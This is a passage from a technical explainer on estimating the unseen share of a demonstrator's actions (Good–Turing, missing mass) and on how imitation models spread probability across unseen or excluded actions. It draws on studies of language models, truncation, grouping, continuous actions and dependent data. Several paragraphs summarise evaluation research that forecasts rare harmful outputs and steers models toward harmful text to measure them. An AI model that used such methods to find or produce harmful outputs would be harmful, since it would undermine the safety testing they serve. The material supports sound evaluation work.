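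A token in held-out text counts as novel if its context, the two or three tokens before it, occurs in the training text but is never followed there by that token. The share of held-out tokens that are novel is therefore an average of M over many situations. For two-token contexts, this share was 79 per cent when the context occurred once in training, and it fell roughly in proportion to F^(−0.23), where F is the number of occurrences. At that rate, the share halves when a context becomes about 20 times as frequent. For three-token contexts, the exponent was −0.21. Across all the two-token contexts that occurred in training, 28 per cent of the held-out tokens were novel.

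Good–Turing estimates made from the training text alone followed this decline closely but were too low, at 87 to 88 per cent of the measured share for two-token contexts. The shortfall was similar when the researchers split the training text in two and used one part to predict novelty in the other, so differences between the training and held-out texts can't be the only cause.

They also measured the probability each model gave to tokens that had followed the same three-token context in training. Subtracting this from 1 gives Q:

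| Model | Q after one pass | Q after four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Without n-gram memory | 78% | 59% |
| With n-gram memory | 57% | 31% |

Q fell in both models, but the plain model also improved in a way that the total doesn't show. Its probability on validation-only tokens, those that followed the context in held-out text but never in training, rose from 1.3 to 6 per cent. The plain model was therefore moving probability from other unseen tokens to ones that people use. The part of Q on usable tokens was probably larger than 6 per cent, because the held-out text is a finite sample.

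The model with the memory got worse at predicting novel tokens. Over the first three passes, its average log loss on them rose from 7.5 to 9.0 nats, while the plain model's fell from 6.9 to 5.6. A model that gave all 8,192 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 9.0.

Near the end of the third pass, the memory model was also badly overconfident. If its probabilities had been right, its average log loss would have been 2.93 nats, but on held-out text it was 5.26. The plain model's figures were 3.59 and 3.58, so its confidence was about right on average.

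### How recorded actions crowd out the others

Yu and colleagues explain the memory model's decline by a process they call crowding-out. Take a single context, and let C be the token that follows it in training. Suppose that each training step can change the logits directly. A step of size η on the log loss raises C's logit by η(1 − q(C)) and lowers the logit of every other token v by η q(v). Under softmax, the odds of C against an unseen token u, q(C)/q(u), are the exponential of the difference between their logits. One step therefore multiplies these odds by

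exp[η(1 − q(C) + q(u))].

This factor is above 1 as long as q(C) is below 1, so every repetition of C raises the odds of C over every unseen token. If q(C) is 0.5, q(u) is 0.01 and η is 0.5, a single step raises the odds of C over u from 50:1 to about 65:1.

The formula describes u's odds relative to C, but u's own probability can rise for a while. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to some wrong token, 0.01 to C and 0.001 to u. One step on C with η = 1 takes so much probability from the wrong token that u doubles to about 0.002, while C rises to 0.056. Once C is the most probable token, each small step on C lowers u's probability as well as its odds relative to C.

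A real network shares parameters between contexts, so training on one context may raise the probability of an unseen token in another. In the training text, "dog" follows "petting your" once and "cat" never does, though both occur in held-out text. Between the first and fifth training passes, the probability of both words rose in the plain model, while in the model with the memory the probability of "dog" rose and that of "cat" fell.

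An experiment supports this explanation. From the second pass on, the researchers left out the loss at a random 2 per cent of three-token contexts. In the memory model, the probability on recorded tokens fell from 43 to 40 per cent in those contexts, while it rose to 69 per cent in contexts that were trained as usual. In the plain model, it rose from 22 to 39 per cent in the contexts whose loss was left out, nearly matching the 41 per cent in the others. The memory had made the model learn each context almost separately, so training on similar contexts did little to support the probability of tokens unseen in that context.

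The paper is a preprint, and its evidence is limited to small models, mostly with one random seed. The researchers also picked training settings that made the effect easy to see, including a learning rate for the memory 128 times that of the rest of the network. The same pattern appeared in a 12-layer model with a memory like the one DeepSeek uses, but training failed for the matching model without a memory, so that result has no baseline.

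The gap between training and held-out loss also depends on the size of the training text, and it shrank by more than a factor of ten as the text grew from 6 million to 994 million tokens. The plain model's held-out loss kept improving until the seventh pass, so repetition isn't harmful in itself. But a designer who trains on a small record for many passes should check whether Q is falling on the actions the demonstrator still needs.

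### Measuring Q

For a single choice from a list, one run of the network gives every probability needed to calculate Q exactly. Yu and colleagues calculated their figures this way, using the full vocabulary, and averaged them over about 8,000 positions. Numerical precision can be a problem for individual rare actions. In some of Yu and colleagues' other measurements, probabilities below about 6 in 100 million were indistinguishable.

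There are too many possible long outputs to list, so we have to sample some and check each one against the record. If 60 of 2,000 replies sampled from the clerk's imitator are unseen, Q is about 3 per cent, give or take 0.75 points at 95 per cent confidence. If a supervisor then reads those 60 and judges that the clerk would never give 45 of them, the part of Q on excluded actions is about 2.25 per cent. It is easy to draw more samples from the imitator, but estimating M more precisely would take more of the clerk's time.

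The supervisor can also apply Good–Turing to the imitator's own samples to estimate how much of its behaviour remains unexamined. If ten of the 2,000 sampled replies occur only once, the chance that the next reply will differ from all 2,000 is about 0.5 per cent. This figure is not an estimate of Q, because some of those new replies may be in the clerk's record.

### Answers that include "everything else"

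In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use missing mass to decide how far to trust a language model's sampled answers. Conformal prediction calibrates a cut-off on examples with known answers, so that the set of answers it produces contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.

For an open-ended question, the set can list only answers the model has produced. Noorani and colleagues therefore add the option "Everything Else", which stands for every answer not yet sampled. A set with this option always includes the correct answer but tells the user very little, so the method is designed to use the option as rarely as possible. If the samples contain the correct answer to 70 per cent of questions, the method must add the option for at least another 20 per cent of questions to guarantee that 90 per cent of sets include the correct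 answer.

Taking more samples reduces the need for this option, but the benefit varies between questions. If each possible answer has a probability p, taking one more sample after the first t lowers the expected missing mass by

Σ p²(1 − p)^t.

Noorani and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total number of samples, the best policy is to sample each question until this reduction falls below a threshold, which is the same for every question.

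The reduction is the chance that two further samples give the same answer, and that none of the first t samples gave it. A simple estimate is 2F₂/(t(t − 1)), where F₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. It comes from leaving out two samples at a time, whereas Good–Turing leaves out one. (The paper develops its own estimator from Good–Turing.) Suppose two questions each have 20 samples, including six answers seen only once, so the estimated missing mass is 30 per cent for both. The other 14 samples all give the same answer for the first question, while for the second they give five answers twice each and one answer four times. The estimated reduction is zero for the first question and 2.6 percentage points for the second, so the second should get the next sample.

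The theorem assumes that the model's answers follow the true distribution, as they would for a perfect imitator. The practical method doesn't need that assumption because its guarantee comes from the calibration examples. However, the guarantee only holds on average over questions, so it may fail for a particular kind of question. On three open-ended tasks with two language models, the method gave fewer uninformative sets than earlier methods.

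### Outputs too rare to sample

Sampling is a poor way to estimate very small probabilities. An output with a probability of one in a million has a 94 per cent chance of not appearing in 65,536 samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for better methods and tested them on small models that always output their highest-scoring token. They estimated how often random inputs would produce a particular token, choosing tokens with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

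This probability comes from random inputs rather than from the imitator's random choice in one situation, so it is not Q. The methods are still relevant because they deal with the same difficulty.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is 10,000 times more likely under the new distribution counts 1/10,000 as much. A second method splits the network's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

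Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's tests. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, but the researchers first adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, which wouldn't be known in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the raw estimates on the same tasks. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of the sampled inputs produced them, while recombination tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. Eight steps with a one-in-ten chance each, for example, give a probability of one in 100 million. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but varied more in accuracy from token to token. Recombination did better on measures that penalised underestimates heavily, so it may suit a designer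 who prefers false alarms to missed dangers.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare full-length outputs. Its method repeatedly cuts a text at some point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects each new version in a way that favours unusual texts, then reweights the results to recover the original probabilities. The paper tests this on a small model trained on children's stories, estimating, for example, how often the model writes something very hard to read. Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that is closer to measuring Q. It keeps the prompt fixed, steers the model towards harmful outputs, and uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would produce them.

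Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely an unwanted output is on the worst prompt among many more than they can test. They measure the probability p of that output for each prompt in a small test set, and assume that the upper tail of −log(−log p) follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extreme values. Under this assumption, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

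For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the output with probability p of one in a million, and for the worst in 1,000 p is one in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 100,000 will produce the output about 1.7 per cent of the time.

Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 in tests of misuse, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this forecast, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third were too low. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. It could also help forecast the largest Q over many situations, provided Q has a similar tail.

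### Cutting off the remainder

Even a small probability on unlikely actions can become a problem if later training amplifies it, as Cohen and colleagues found with the language model Mixtral. Designers often remove the least likely actions after training. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable actions. Nucleus truncation keeps the smallest set of top actions whose total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. Both then scale up the remaining probabilities so they add up to one.

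Neither rule depends on whether the demonstrator would take an action. Suppose that in one situation the clerk gives a standard reply 90 per cent of the time, an apology 6 per cent, a referral 3 per cent and a hold for suspected fraud 1 per cent. The imitator copies these proportions but puts 2 per cent of its probability on excluded replies. A promise to waive all fees gets 1.5 points of this, and 50 other replies share the rest. The fraud hold gets 0.98 per cent, less than the promise.

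| Rule | Replies kept | Probability on excluded replies | Fraud hold kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 55 | 2% | yes |
| Nucleus, 95% | 3 | 0 | no |
| Nucleus, 98% | 4 | 1.5% | no |
| Nucleus, 99% | 5 | 1.5% | yes |

With a cut-off of 95 per cent, the rule removes every excluded reply, but it also removes the fraud hold. In 100,000 requests of this kind, the clerk would use the hold about 1,000 times and the truncated imitator would never use it. A cut-off of 98 per cent leaves the promise in and still removes the hold. No cut-off can remove the promise and keep the hold, because the imitator wrongly gives the promise a higher probability than the hold.

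Nucleus truncation also removes little when the tail is flat. With 50,000 words and a gap of 10 logits, a 95 per cent nucleus still contains about 46,400 words. Top-k truncation would cut that tail sharply, but the same k would keep the wrong number of actions in other situations. If k is 5 and the demonstrator takes only two actions, top-k keeps at least three that the demonstrator never takes.

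Sparse policies produce zeros inside the network instead. The best-known method is sparsemax, the 2016 replacement for softmax. It subtracts a threshold τ from each score and replaces any negative results with zero:

q(a) = max(z(a) − τ, 0),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.2, τ is 1.25 and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09. Under sparsemax, any action that scores at least 1 below the favourite gets exactly zero, so a gap of 10 logits leaves nothing on the other 49,999 words. In 2018, Kyungjae Lee, Sungjoon Choi and Songhwai Oh used sparsemax in imitation learning to obtain policies that keep several good actions and exclude the rest.

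Sparsemax can't be trained on the ordinary log loss, which is infinite when a recorded action has probability zero. It has its own loss, whose slope with respect to an action's score is q(a) − 1 for the recorded action and q(a) for every other action. Training therefore stops lowering an unseen action's score once its probability reaches zero. A recorded action that starts at probability zero can still gain probability, because its slope is −1 and each step raises its score. Training would raise the fraud hold's score this way only if the hold appeared in the demonstrations.

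## What changes when actions are sequences, continuous or alike?

So far the clerk has chosen from a list of 200 replies, so it was clear whether two demonstrations showed the same reply. But a real clerk writes a reply word by word, and two demonstrations of a robot arm movement almost never reach exactly the same position. M then depends on which actions the designer counts as the same.

### From single steps to whole sequences

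Suppose the clerk handles each request in 20 steps, such as choosing a greeting, looking up the order and setting a deadline. At every step there is a 3 per cent chance of an action that is absent from the record for that step. If the steps are independent, all 20 are familiar with probability 0.97^20, or 0.54, so about 46 per cent of requests involve at least one unseen step. For 100 steps, the figure is 95 per cent. (If the steps depend on one another, the figure for 20 steps could be anywhere from 3 to 60 per cent.)

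The uncertainty about the imitator grows in the same way. For a single choice, a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats kept Q between 1.2 and 6.1 per cent. If every step meets that limit independently, the imitator takes at least one unseen step in 21 to 72 per cent of requests.

Counting whole sequences as actions can make M far larger. Suppose each of the 20 steps offers two options, and the clerk picks the usual one 80 per cent of the time. A record of 1,000 requests then contains both options at every step, about 800 times and 200 times. Yet even the most common sequence has a probability of only 0.8^20, or 1.2 per cent, and most sequences are much rarer. On average, about 82 per cent of the clerk's next requests would follow a sequence not in the record. With 40 steps, the figure is 99.98 per cent.

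Good–Turing gives the right answer here, because nearly all the long sequences in the record are singletons, but the answer isn't very useful. An imitator that perfectly copies the clerk's probabilities at each step also produces a new sequence 82 per cent of the time, so a high Q for sequences doesn't indicate a fault. An imitator that only repeats recorded sequences has a Q of zero, but its total variation from the clerk is at least 0.82.

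To count single steps, the designer must decide how much of the history is part of the situation. If all earlier choices count, the number of matching demonstrations shrinks with every step. In the two-option example, a typical history matches only about one of the 1,000 demonstrations after 14 steps. From then on, almost no step appears in the demonstrations in its exact situation, although the clerk is doing nothing unusual.

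### Merging actions that mean the same

Grouping equivalent actions lowers M. Suppose 14 of the clerk's 30 singletons are rewordings of common replies, ten form five pairs, each with a shared meaning, and six are unlike anything else in the record. Merging the equivalent replies leaves only those six as singletons, and the estimate falls from 3 to 0.6 per cent.

Merging actions into groups can't raise the number of singletons, because the one demonstration in a group that occurs once was already a singleton. M can't rise either, since a group is unseen only if all its members are. The limits on Q still hold if the designer counts both M and Q by group, because grouping can't increase the total variation or the KL divergence between two policies. But an imitator that matches the clerk's groups perfectly may still choose very differently within them.

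Some groupings follow from the structure of the task. On an empty noughts-and-crosses board, rotation and reflection reduce the nine opening moves to three types: corner, edge and centre. If a record shows only openings in the top left corner, eight of the nine squares are unseen, but only two of the three types are.

For text, someone or something has to judge whether two replies mean the same. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, put two answers in the same class if each implies the other. They then apply Good–Turing to the classes and estimate how many meanings a model could produce in response to a question:

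number of meanings ≈ kn/(n − F₁),

where n is the number of sampled answers, k the number of classes among them and F₁ the number of classes that occur once. If ten answers fall into four classes and two of those occur once, the estimate is 40/8, or five meanings.

This formula assumes that if unseen meanings hold a fifth of the probability, they also make up a fifth of all meanings. Unseen meanings are usually rarer than seen ones, so there are probably more of them than the formula suggests. It also divides by zero if every answer has a different meaning, in which case McCabe and colleagues use a measure based on how strongly each pair of answers agrees. They used the resulting count to correct an estimate of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. With ten answers per question, the correction reduced the error relative to an estimate from 100 answers in all 20 combinations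 of model and question set.

Sorting answers into classes forces a yes-or-no decision about whether each near-paraphrase counts as the same answer. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, partly avoid this by combining a Good–Turing estimate with a graph that weights the links between answers by how much they imply one another.

### Fine groups and coarse groups

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (October 2026), Spangher, Ho and colleagues show how much the size of the groups matters. They collected short instructions, such as "no filler words", that improve a language model's performance on a task, and used Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next instruction would be new. For each of five tests, they collected 180 instructions in three runs and grouped them by word overlap, the number of distinct words two instructions share divided by the number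 that occur in either.

When instructions had to overlap by at least one half to count as the same, nearly every instruction formed its own group, and the estimated chance that the next instruction would form a new group stayed near 1. With a threshold of one quarter, the same instructions seemed to come from a limited number of groups, estimated at about 191 for HoVer, a fact-checking test, and about 550 for IFBench, a test of following instructions.

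These totals come from a formula named after the statistician Anne Chao,

S + F₁(F₁ − 1)/[2(F₂ + 1)],

where S is the number of distinct groups collected, and F₁ and F₂ are the numbers that occur once and twice. It tends to underestimate the true total. For the clerk's ungrouped replies it gives about 120, so the clerk would eventually use at least 40 or so of the unseen ones. If all 180 instructions were singletons, it would give 16,290.

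Spangher and colleagues point out that grouping by words leaves paraphrases separate, which inflates the number of singletons, so they call their curves upper bounds on novelty. For example, "We can refund you" and "Your money is on its way" share no words and would stay separate. But grouping by words can also merge sentences with opposite meanings. "We can refund you" and "We cannot refund you" share three of five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6, so even the finer rule would merge them. The curves are upper bounds only if such wrong merges are rare.

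Grouping aside, the totals are also uncertain because each run produced its instructions as a batch rather than independently. For the question-answering test HotpotQA, the estimate from all the runs was 337, but leaving out one run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498.

### Choosing the groups

Good–Turing treats each demonstration in turn as if it were the next one, which works only if the grouping would have been the same without that demonstration. An analyst who groups the replies after reading the record can unintentionally break this condition. For example, each of the 30 singletons shares something with a frequent reply, even if only a greeting. If the analyst merges every singleton into a frequent reply on that basis, the estimate falls to zero, although the clerk still produces new replies as often as before.

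A designer can avoid this by writing down the rule in advance, or by forming the groups from the first 500 replies and counting new groups in the other 500. The designer can also compare several rules if they list them all beforehand and widen the margin. For 1,000 demonstrations, the general 95 per cent margin grows from ±0.16 for one rule to ±0.20 for the best of ten.

A grouping rule can hide a dangerous action even if it is fixed in advance. If "offers a refund" is one group and the record contains 300 ordinary refunds, an offer to refund ten times the payment counts as seen. An imitator could make that offer 5 per cent of the time and still have a Q of zero. Human reviewers who look only at unseen actions would also miss it.

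The groups should therefore depend on consequences as well as meaning or wording. A designer might merge two replies only if either would be acceptable whenever the other is. Refunds larger than the payment would then form their own group, with no examples in the record, even if they were worded like ordinary refunds. This rule leaves many singletons, but it errs on the side of overstating M.

### Which unseen action gets the probability

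A model can keep similar actions separate instead of grouping them, and still use their similarity to divide the probability it reserves for unseen actions. Language models based on word counts did this long before neural networks replaced them. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) gives the example of "party on Tuesday". A record may contain "party on" 20 times but never followed by "Tuesday", so the phrase's recorded frequency is zero, which is clearly too low.

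Katz back-off, which Slava Katz introduced in 1987, reduces the counts of rare word pairs and passes the probability this frees to unseen pairs. A pair seen r times counts as if it had occurred

(r + 1) n₍ᵣ₊₁₎/nᵣ

times, where nᵣ is the number of different pairs seen r times. This is the Good–Turing correction again. Katz suggested leaving counts above five unchanged, according to *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*. If a word never follows the current one in the record, the model "backs off" and uses the word's overall frequency, scaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

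Suppose the word "on" occurs 20 times in the clerk's letters, followed by "Monday" ten times, "Friday" six times and four other words once each. If the whole record has 1,000 word pairs seen once and 250 seen twice, each pair seen once counts as 2 × 250/1,000, or half an occurrence. (Katz's exact correction differs slightly.) This reduces the count for the four words seen once from four to two, which leaves two of the 20 occurrences, or 10 per cent of the probability, for words that never followed "on".

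Suppose there are only two such words, "Francisco" and "Tuesday". The firm has an office in San Francisco, so "Francisco" occurs 90 times in the letters and "Tuesday" only 30 times. Katz back-off therefore gives "Francisco" three quarters of the 10 per cent, even though it only follows "San".

Kneser–Ney smoothing, from the 1990s, corrects this by counting how many different words come before a word instead of how often the word occurs. It also subtracts the same amount D from every recorded count. With D = ⅓, the six words that follow "on" again give up two occurrences, so the amount to share is the same in both columns:

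| Unseen after "on" | Occurrences | Different words before it | Katz back-off | Kneser–Ney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco | 90 | 1 | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Tuesday | 30 | 14 | 2.5% | 9.3% |

Both methods have a Q of 10 per cent, so the limits based on M don't distinguish them. They differ in D₁, the part of the KL divergence that measures how well the imitator divides probability among the unseen actions. If M is also 10 per cent and the clerk would write "Tuesday" in 95 per cent of these cases, errors in dividing the unseen probability add 0.11 nats to the KL divergence for Katz back-off and 0.0002 for Kneser–Ney. In the comparisons Goodman reports, a modified Kneser–Ney method that always mixes in the simpler model, even for recorded pairs, consistently beat the other smoothing methods.

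Neither method treats a word's absence from a familiar context as evidence that a rule excludes it. Suppose "guarantee" makes up 2 per cent of the words that follow "can" in the letters, but never occurs in 1,000 uses of "we can". If the 2 per cent rate also applied after "we can", the chance of never seeing the word there would be about two in a billion, so the clerk probably avoids "we can guarantee" on purpose. Back-off would still give "guarantee" a large share of the probability it reserves for unseen words, because the word is common after "can".

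Word classes use similarity more directly. Goodman notes that a model trained on "party on Monday" and "party on Wednesday" can predict that "party on Tuesday" is likely too. A neural network can do the same without explicit classes. It turns the situation into a list of numbers h, called features, and stores another list w(a) for each action. To score an action, it multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the products, z(a) = w(a)·h.

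Take two features, one for days and one for places. "Monday" and "Tuesday" both have w = (1, 0), and "Francisco" has (0, 1). The network currently gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If training changes only h, a step of size η on a demonstration of "Monday" changes it by η times the difference between Monday's list and the average list under the current probabilities:

η[(1, 0) − (0.4, 0.6)] = η(0.6, −0.6).

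The scores of "Monday" and "Tuesday" both rise by 0.6η, and that of "Francisco" falls by 0.6η, although the record contains neither "Tuesday" nor "Francisco" in this situation. If each score could move independently, the score of "Tuesday" would fall by 0.2η. Once training has widened the gap between the scores of "Tuesday" and "Francisco" to 8, "Tuesday" is about 3,000 times as probable as "Francisco".

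The network would raise the probability of "Tuesday" just as much if the office were closed on Tuesdays and the clerk never offered that day. To learn the exception, it would need a feature that distinguishes Tuesday. A prior that favours simple behaviour has a similar effect, since "any weekday" is a simpler rule than "any weekday except Tuesday".

A limit on Q therefore only weakly limits the probability of any single action. If Q may be as high as 3 per cent, an imitator with shared features could put nearly all of that 3 per cent on one of the clerk's 120 unseen replies without exceeding the limit.

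### Actions that never repeat exactly

A robot's commands are positions, speeds or forces, which vary continuously. If the demonstrator's actions have a probability density over these values, each exact value has probability zero. The values in any finite record then have a total probability of zero, so M is exactly 1, however long the record is. The Good–Turing estimate is also 1, because each recorded value appears only once.

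Rounding doesn't help much, because an arm with seven joints, each recorded to one part in a thousand, still has 10²¹ possible positions. Without rounding, an imitator that has a density, like the demonstrator, gives all its probability to unseen actions, so Q equals M whether the imitator is good or terrible. Total variation fails in a different way, because a clone that only repeats recorded positions is at the maximum distance of 1 from the demonstrator even if their movements look identical.

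Measuring the distance between actions makes the question meaningful again. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, defines M(r) as the probability that a new observation lies farther than r from every recorded one. The corresponding estimate, GT(r), is the share of recorded observations with no other recorded observation within r. When actions are discrete and any two different ones are farther apart than r, both reduce to the usual definitions.

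M(r) depends strongly on r and on the number of dimensions. Suppose 100 demonstrated positions are spread uniformly over a line one metre long, a square with one-metre sides, or a cube with one-metre edges. Ignoring what happens near the boundaries, the average M(r) is:

| Distance r | Line | Square | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 mm | 82% | 99.97% | nearly 100% |
| 1 cm | 13% | 97% | 99.96% |
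| 5 cm | 0.003% | 45% | 95% |
| 10 cm | nearly 0 | 4% | 66% |

The right row depends on the task, and there is no statistical rule for choosing it. If a gripper can be 5 mm off and still hold the object, 5 mm is a reasonable threshold for grasping. Near a blade, using that threshold might mean counting a safe position and a dangerous one as the same. As with groups, the designer should choose the threshold r before examining the record.

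A distance doesn't sort actions into groups, however. If r is 1 cm, a position at 0 cm matches one at 0.8 cm, which matches one at 1.6 cm, but the outer two don't match each other. Standard proofs for Good–Turing rely on separate groups, and Maurer needed a different argument. He shows that the bias is again between 0 and 1/N, and that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|M(r) − GT(r)| ≤ 1/N + √(3/(Nδ)).

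With 1,000 demonstrations, the margin at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) is ±0.25, compared with ±0.16 for separate actions. At 99 per cent confidence, the margins are ±0.55 and ±0.19, respectively. Maurer leaves open whether the margin can grow more slowly as the required confidence rises.

If only an upper limit matters, he offers a better one, based on the share T of the last m demonstrations that had no earlier demonstration within r. The chance that M(r) exceeds T by more than t is at most exp(−mt²/2). With m = 500, we can be 95 per cent confident that M(r) is at most 11 percentage points above T. Testing the second half of the record against the first also works, as it did for the clerk's replies.

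These limits apply to the record already collected. Predicting M(r) for another record of the same size can be much harder, as Maurer shows with an example in very many dimensions. Most of the demonstrator's actions lie on a sphere of radius 1, where random points are nearly all about 1.41 apart, and a few lie exactly at the centre. If r = 1.2 and the record contains the centre, every possible action lies within r of it, so M(r) is zero. Without the centre, nearly every new action is more than r from all the recorded ones, so M(r) is close to 1. A single demonstration can therefore change M(r) from nearly 1 to zero. If half of all records contain the centre, the average M(r) is about 0.5, which is far from the value for any one record.

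Such extreme swings can't happen in one or two dimensions once the record is reasonably long. But Maurer's general bounds get worse as the dimension grows, and for a seven-jointed arm with 1,000 demonstrations the worst-case bound is useless. He argues that real data often vary in far fewer ways than the number of recorded values suggests. For example, an arm that always reaches for a cup on the same table uses only a small part of its range.

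The limits linking M and Q still hold unchanged, because "farther than r from every recorded action" is an event like any other. For the clone that only repeats recorded positions, the Wasserstein distance is a more suitable measure than total variation. It is the average distance probability would have to move to turn one policy into the other, and Maurer notes that it is at least r × M(r). In the line example, with r = 1 cm, the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.3 mm.

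Distance can sometimes separate excluded actions from merely unseen ones. Maurer's anomaly detection method assumes that every normal point is more than a known distance γ from every anomalous one. For an imitator, the normal points are the demonstrator's possible actions and the anomalous ones are the excluded actions. A filter that rejects anything farther than γ from the record blocks every excluded action, but it also wrongly blocks a share M(γ) of the demonstrator's own actions. The designer has to know γ from outside the record, and for a guard and a blade it may be too small to be useful.

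### New parts and new combinations

Many actions consist of several parts. A letter from the clerk may contain an apology, a refund, a deadline and a form to fill in, all of which also occur in other letters. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to such cases. Each part j occurs in a letter with probability p(j), and these probabilities needn't sum to one. The missing mass is then the sum of p(j) over parts absent from the record, which is the expected number of new parts in the next letter.

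As usual, the estimate is the number of parts that occur in exactly one letter divided by the number of letters. If 40 paragraphs each occur in only one of the clerk's 1,000 letters, the next letter should contain 0.04 new paragraphs on average, or about one new paragraph every 25 letters.

This number can exceed one, unlike a probability. Ayed and colleagues applied the estimator to genetic variants in selected regions of the human genome. From a sample of 20 Yoruba people, they estimated that the next person would add 88 new variants, with a 95 per cent interval of 65 to 125. With a sample of 40, the estimate fell to 27.

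The bias is at most W/N, where W is the average number of parts per letter and N is the number of letters. This holds even if some parts tend to occur together, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The confidence interval, however, relies on the parts occurring independently. If a clerk always encloses a form with a refund, those parts are not independent, and the interval may be too narrow.

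The estimator doesn't count new combinations of familiar parts. If the clerk has 30 standard paragraphs and each appears in dozens of letters, the estimated number of new parts is zero. But those 30 paragraphs allow about a billion combinations, and 1,000 letters can contain at most 1,000 of them. One of the missing combinations might be a letter that admits the firm was at fault and also refuses to pay.

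Some of the most dangerous actions are new combinations of familiar parts. In a longer record, the machine operator often lets the blade turn and often opens the guard after stopping the blade. Opening the guard while the blade is turning adds nothing to the estimate, because both parts are familiar.

Counting pairs of parts can detect such actions. Thirty paragraphs form 435 pairs, and dividing the number of pairs that occur in exactly one letter by the number of letters gives an estimate of how many new pairs the next letter will contain. The confidence interval no longer applies, because pairs that share a paragraph aren't independent. For the operator, "blade turning" together with "guard open" would be an unseen pair, and any probability the imitator gives it would count towards Q.

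## Do the bounds hold when demonstrations are dependent, drifting or tampered with?

Good–Turing needs i.i.d. demonstrations, but the way people collect records often breaks that condition. Suppose ten clerks take turns at a desk, each handling 500 requests, and each clerk has 20 replies that nobody else uses. A record of 1,000 requests covers only two clerks. Their 40 replies appear about 25 times each, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. But M for all ten clerks is 80 per cent, because the record leaves out eight of them.

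If the same 1,000 requests had gone to clerks at random, each of the 200 replies would have appeared five times on average. About seven would have appeared only once, and both the estimate and M would have averaged about 0.7 per cent.

### Demonstrations that depend on one another

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, study this problem for Markov chains, processes whose next step depends only on the present state. Their main example is a "sticky" chain, which usually stays in its current state. For instance, an operator might choose among 10,000 machine settings while a recorder notes the setting once a second. Each second, the operator has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the current setting and otherwise picks one at random. In 1,000 seconds the operator changes the setting about ten times, so the record contains about 11 settings. In the long run the operator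 spends equal time on all 10,000, so M is 99.9 per cent.

A setting is a singleton only if the operator moves to it and leaves one second later, which has about a one in 10,000 chance of happening at any given second. The average record contains 0.12 singletons, and at least 88 per cent of records contain none. Pananjady and colleagues use a simpler limit, based on the fact that a singleton has to differ from the step before it. That happens at most 1 per cent of the time, so the estimate averages no more than about 0.01 when M is 0.999.

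M here is the long-run share of time on unseen settings. The operator usually stays put, so the chance of a new setting in the next second is only about 1 per cent. If an imitator copies the operator perfectly, starting from the last recorded second, its Q is therefore 1 per cent on the first step, 63 per cent on the hundredth and over 99 per cent on the five-hundredth. The limits linking M and Q still hold, but only if both refer to the same moment.

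Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If a clerk works through a list of 200 replies in order, over and over, the first 100 requests produce 100 singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is 100 per cent. That is correct for the next request, but the long-run M is 50 per cent.

### Leaving out a window

The remedy that Pananjady and colleagues propose is to leave out a whole stretch of the record at a time. Their estimator, WingIt (short for Windowed Good–Turing), has four steps:

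1. Choose a window size w.
2. Take one demonstration and set it aside, together with every demonstration fewer than w steps before or after it.
3. Check whether its action occurs anywhere in the rest of the record.
4. Repeat this for every demonstration. The estimate is the share of demonstrations whose action does not occur in the rest.

With w = 1, this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate. Take the record A A A B B B A A C C C C. No action occurs only once, so Good–Turing gives zero. With w = 4, each A has another A at least four steps away, but none of the three Bs or four Cs has a match that far away, so the estimate is 7/12, or 58 per cent. The method is about as fast as Good–Turing because it needs to store only the first and last position of each action.

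The right window depends on the mixing time T, the number of steps after which the chain has largely forgotten where it started. More exactly, T is the first step at which the distribution of the state is within a total variation of 0.25 of the long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. For the operator, the distance after t steps is about 0.99^t, so T is 138 seconds. The theorem requires a window long enough to bring this distance down to T/N, where N is the length of the record. The mean squared error is then at most

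C · w/N,

where C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. A sufficient window is about T log(N/T), so the error depends on N/T, which acts as an effective sample size. The operator's 1,000 seconds are worth only about seven independent demonstrations.

The comparison of the two estimators for the 10,000 settings uses windows of about 200, 430, 660 and 890 seconds. All the figures are averages over many records.

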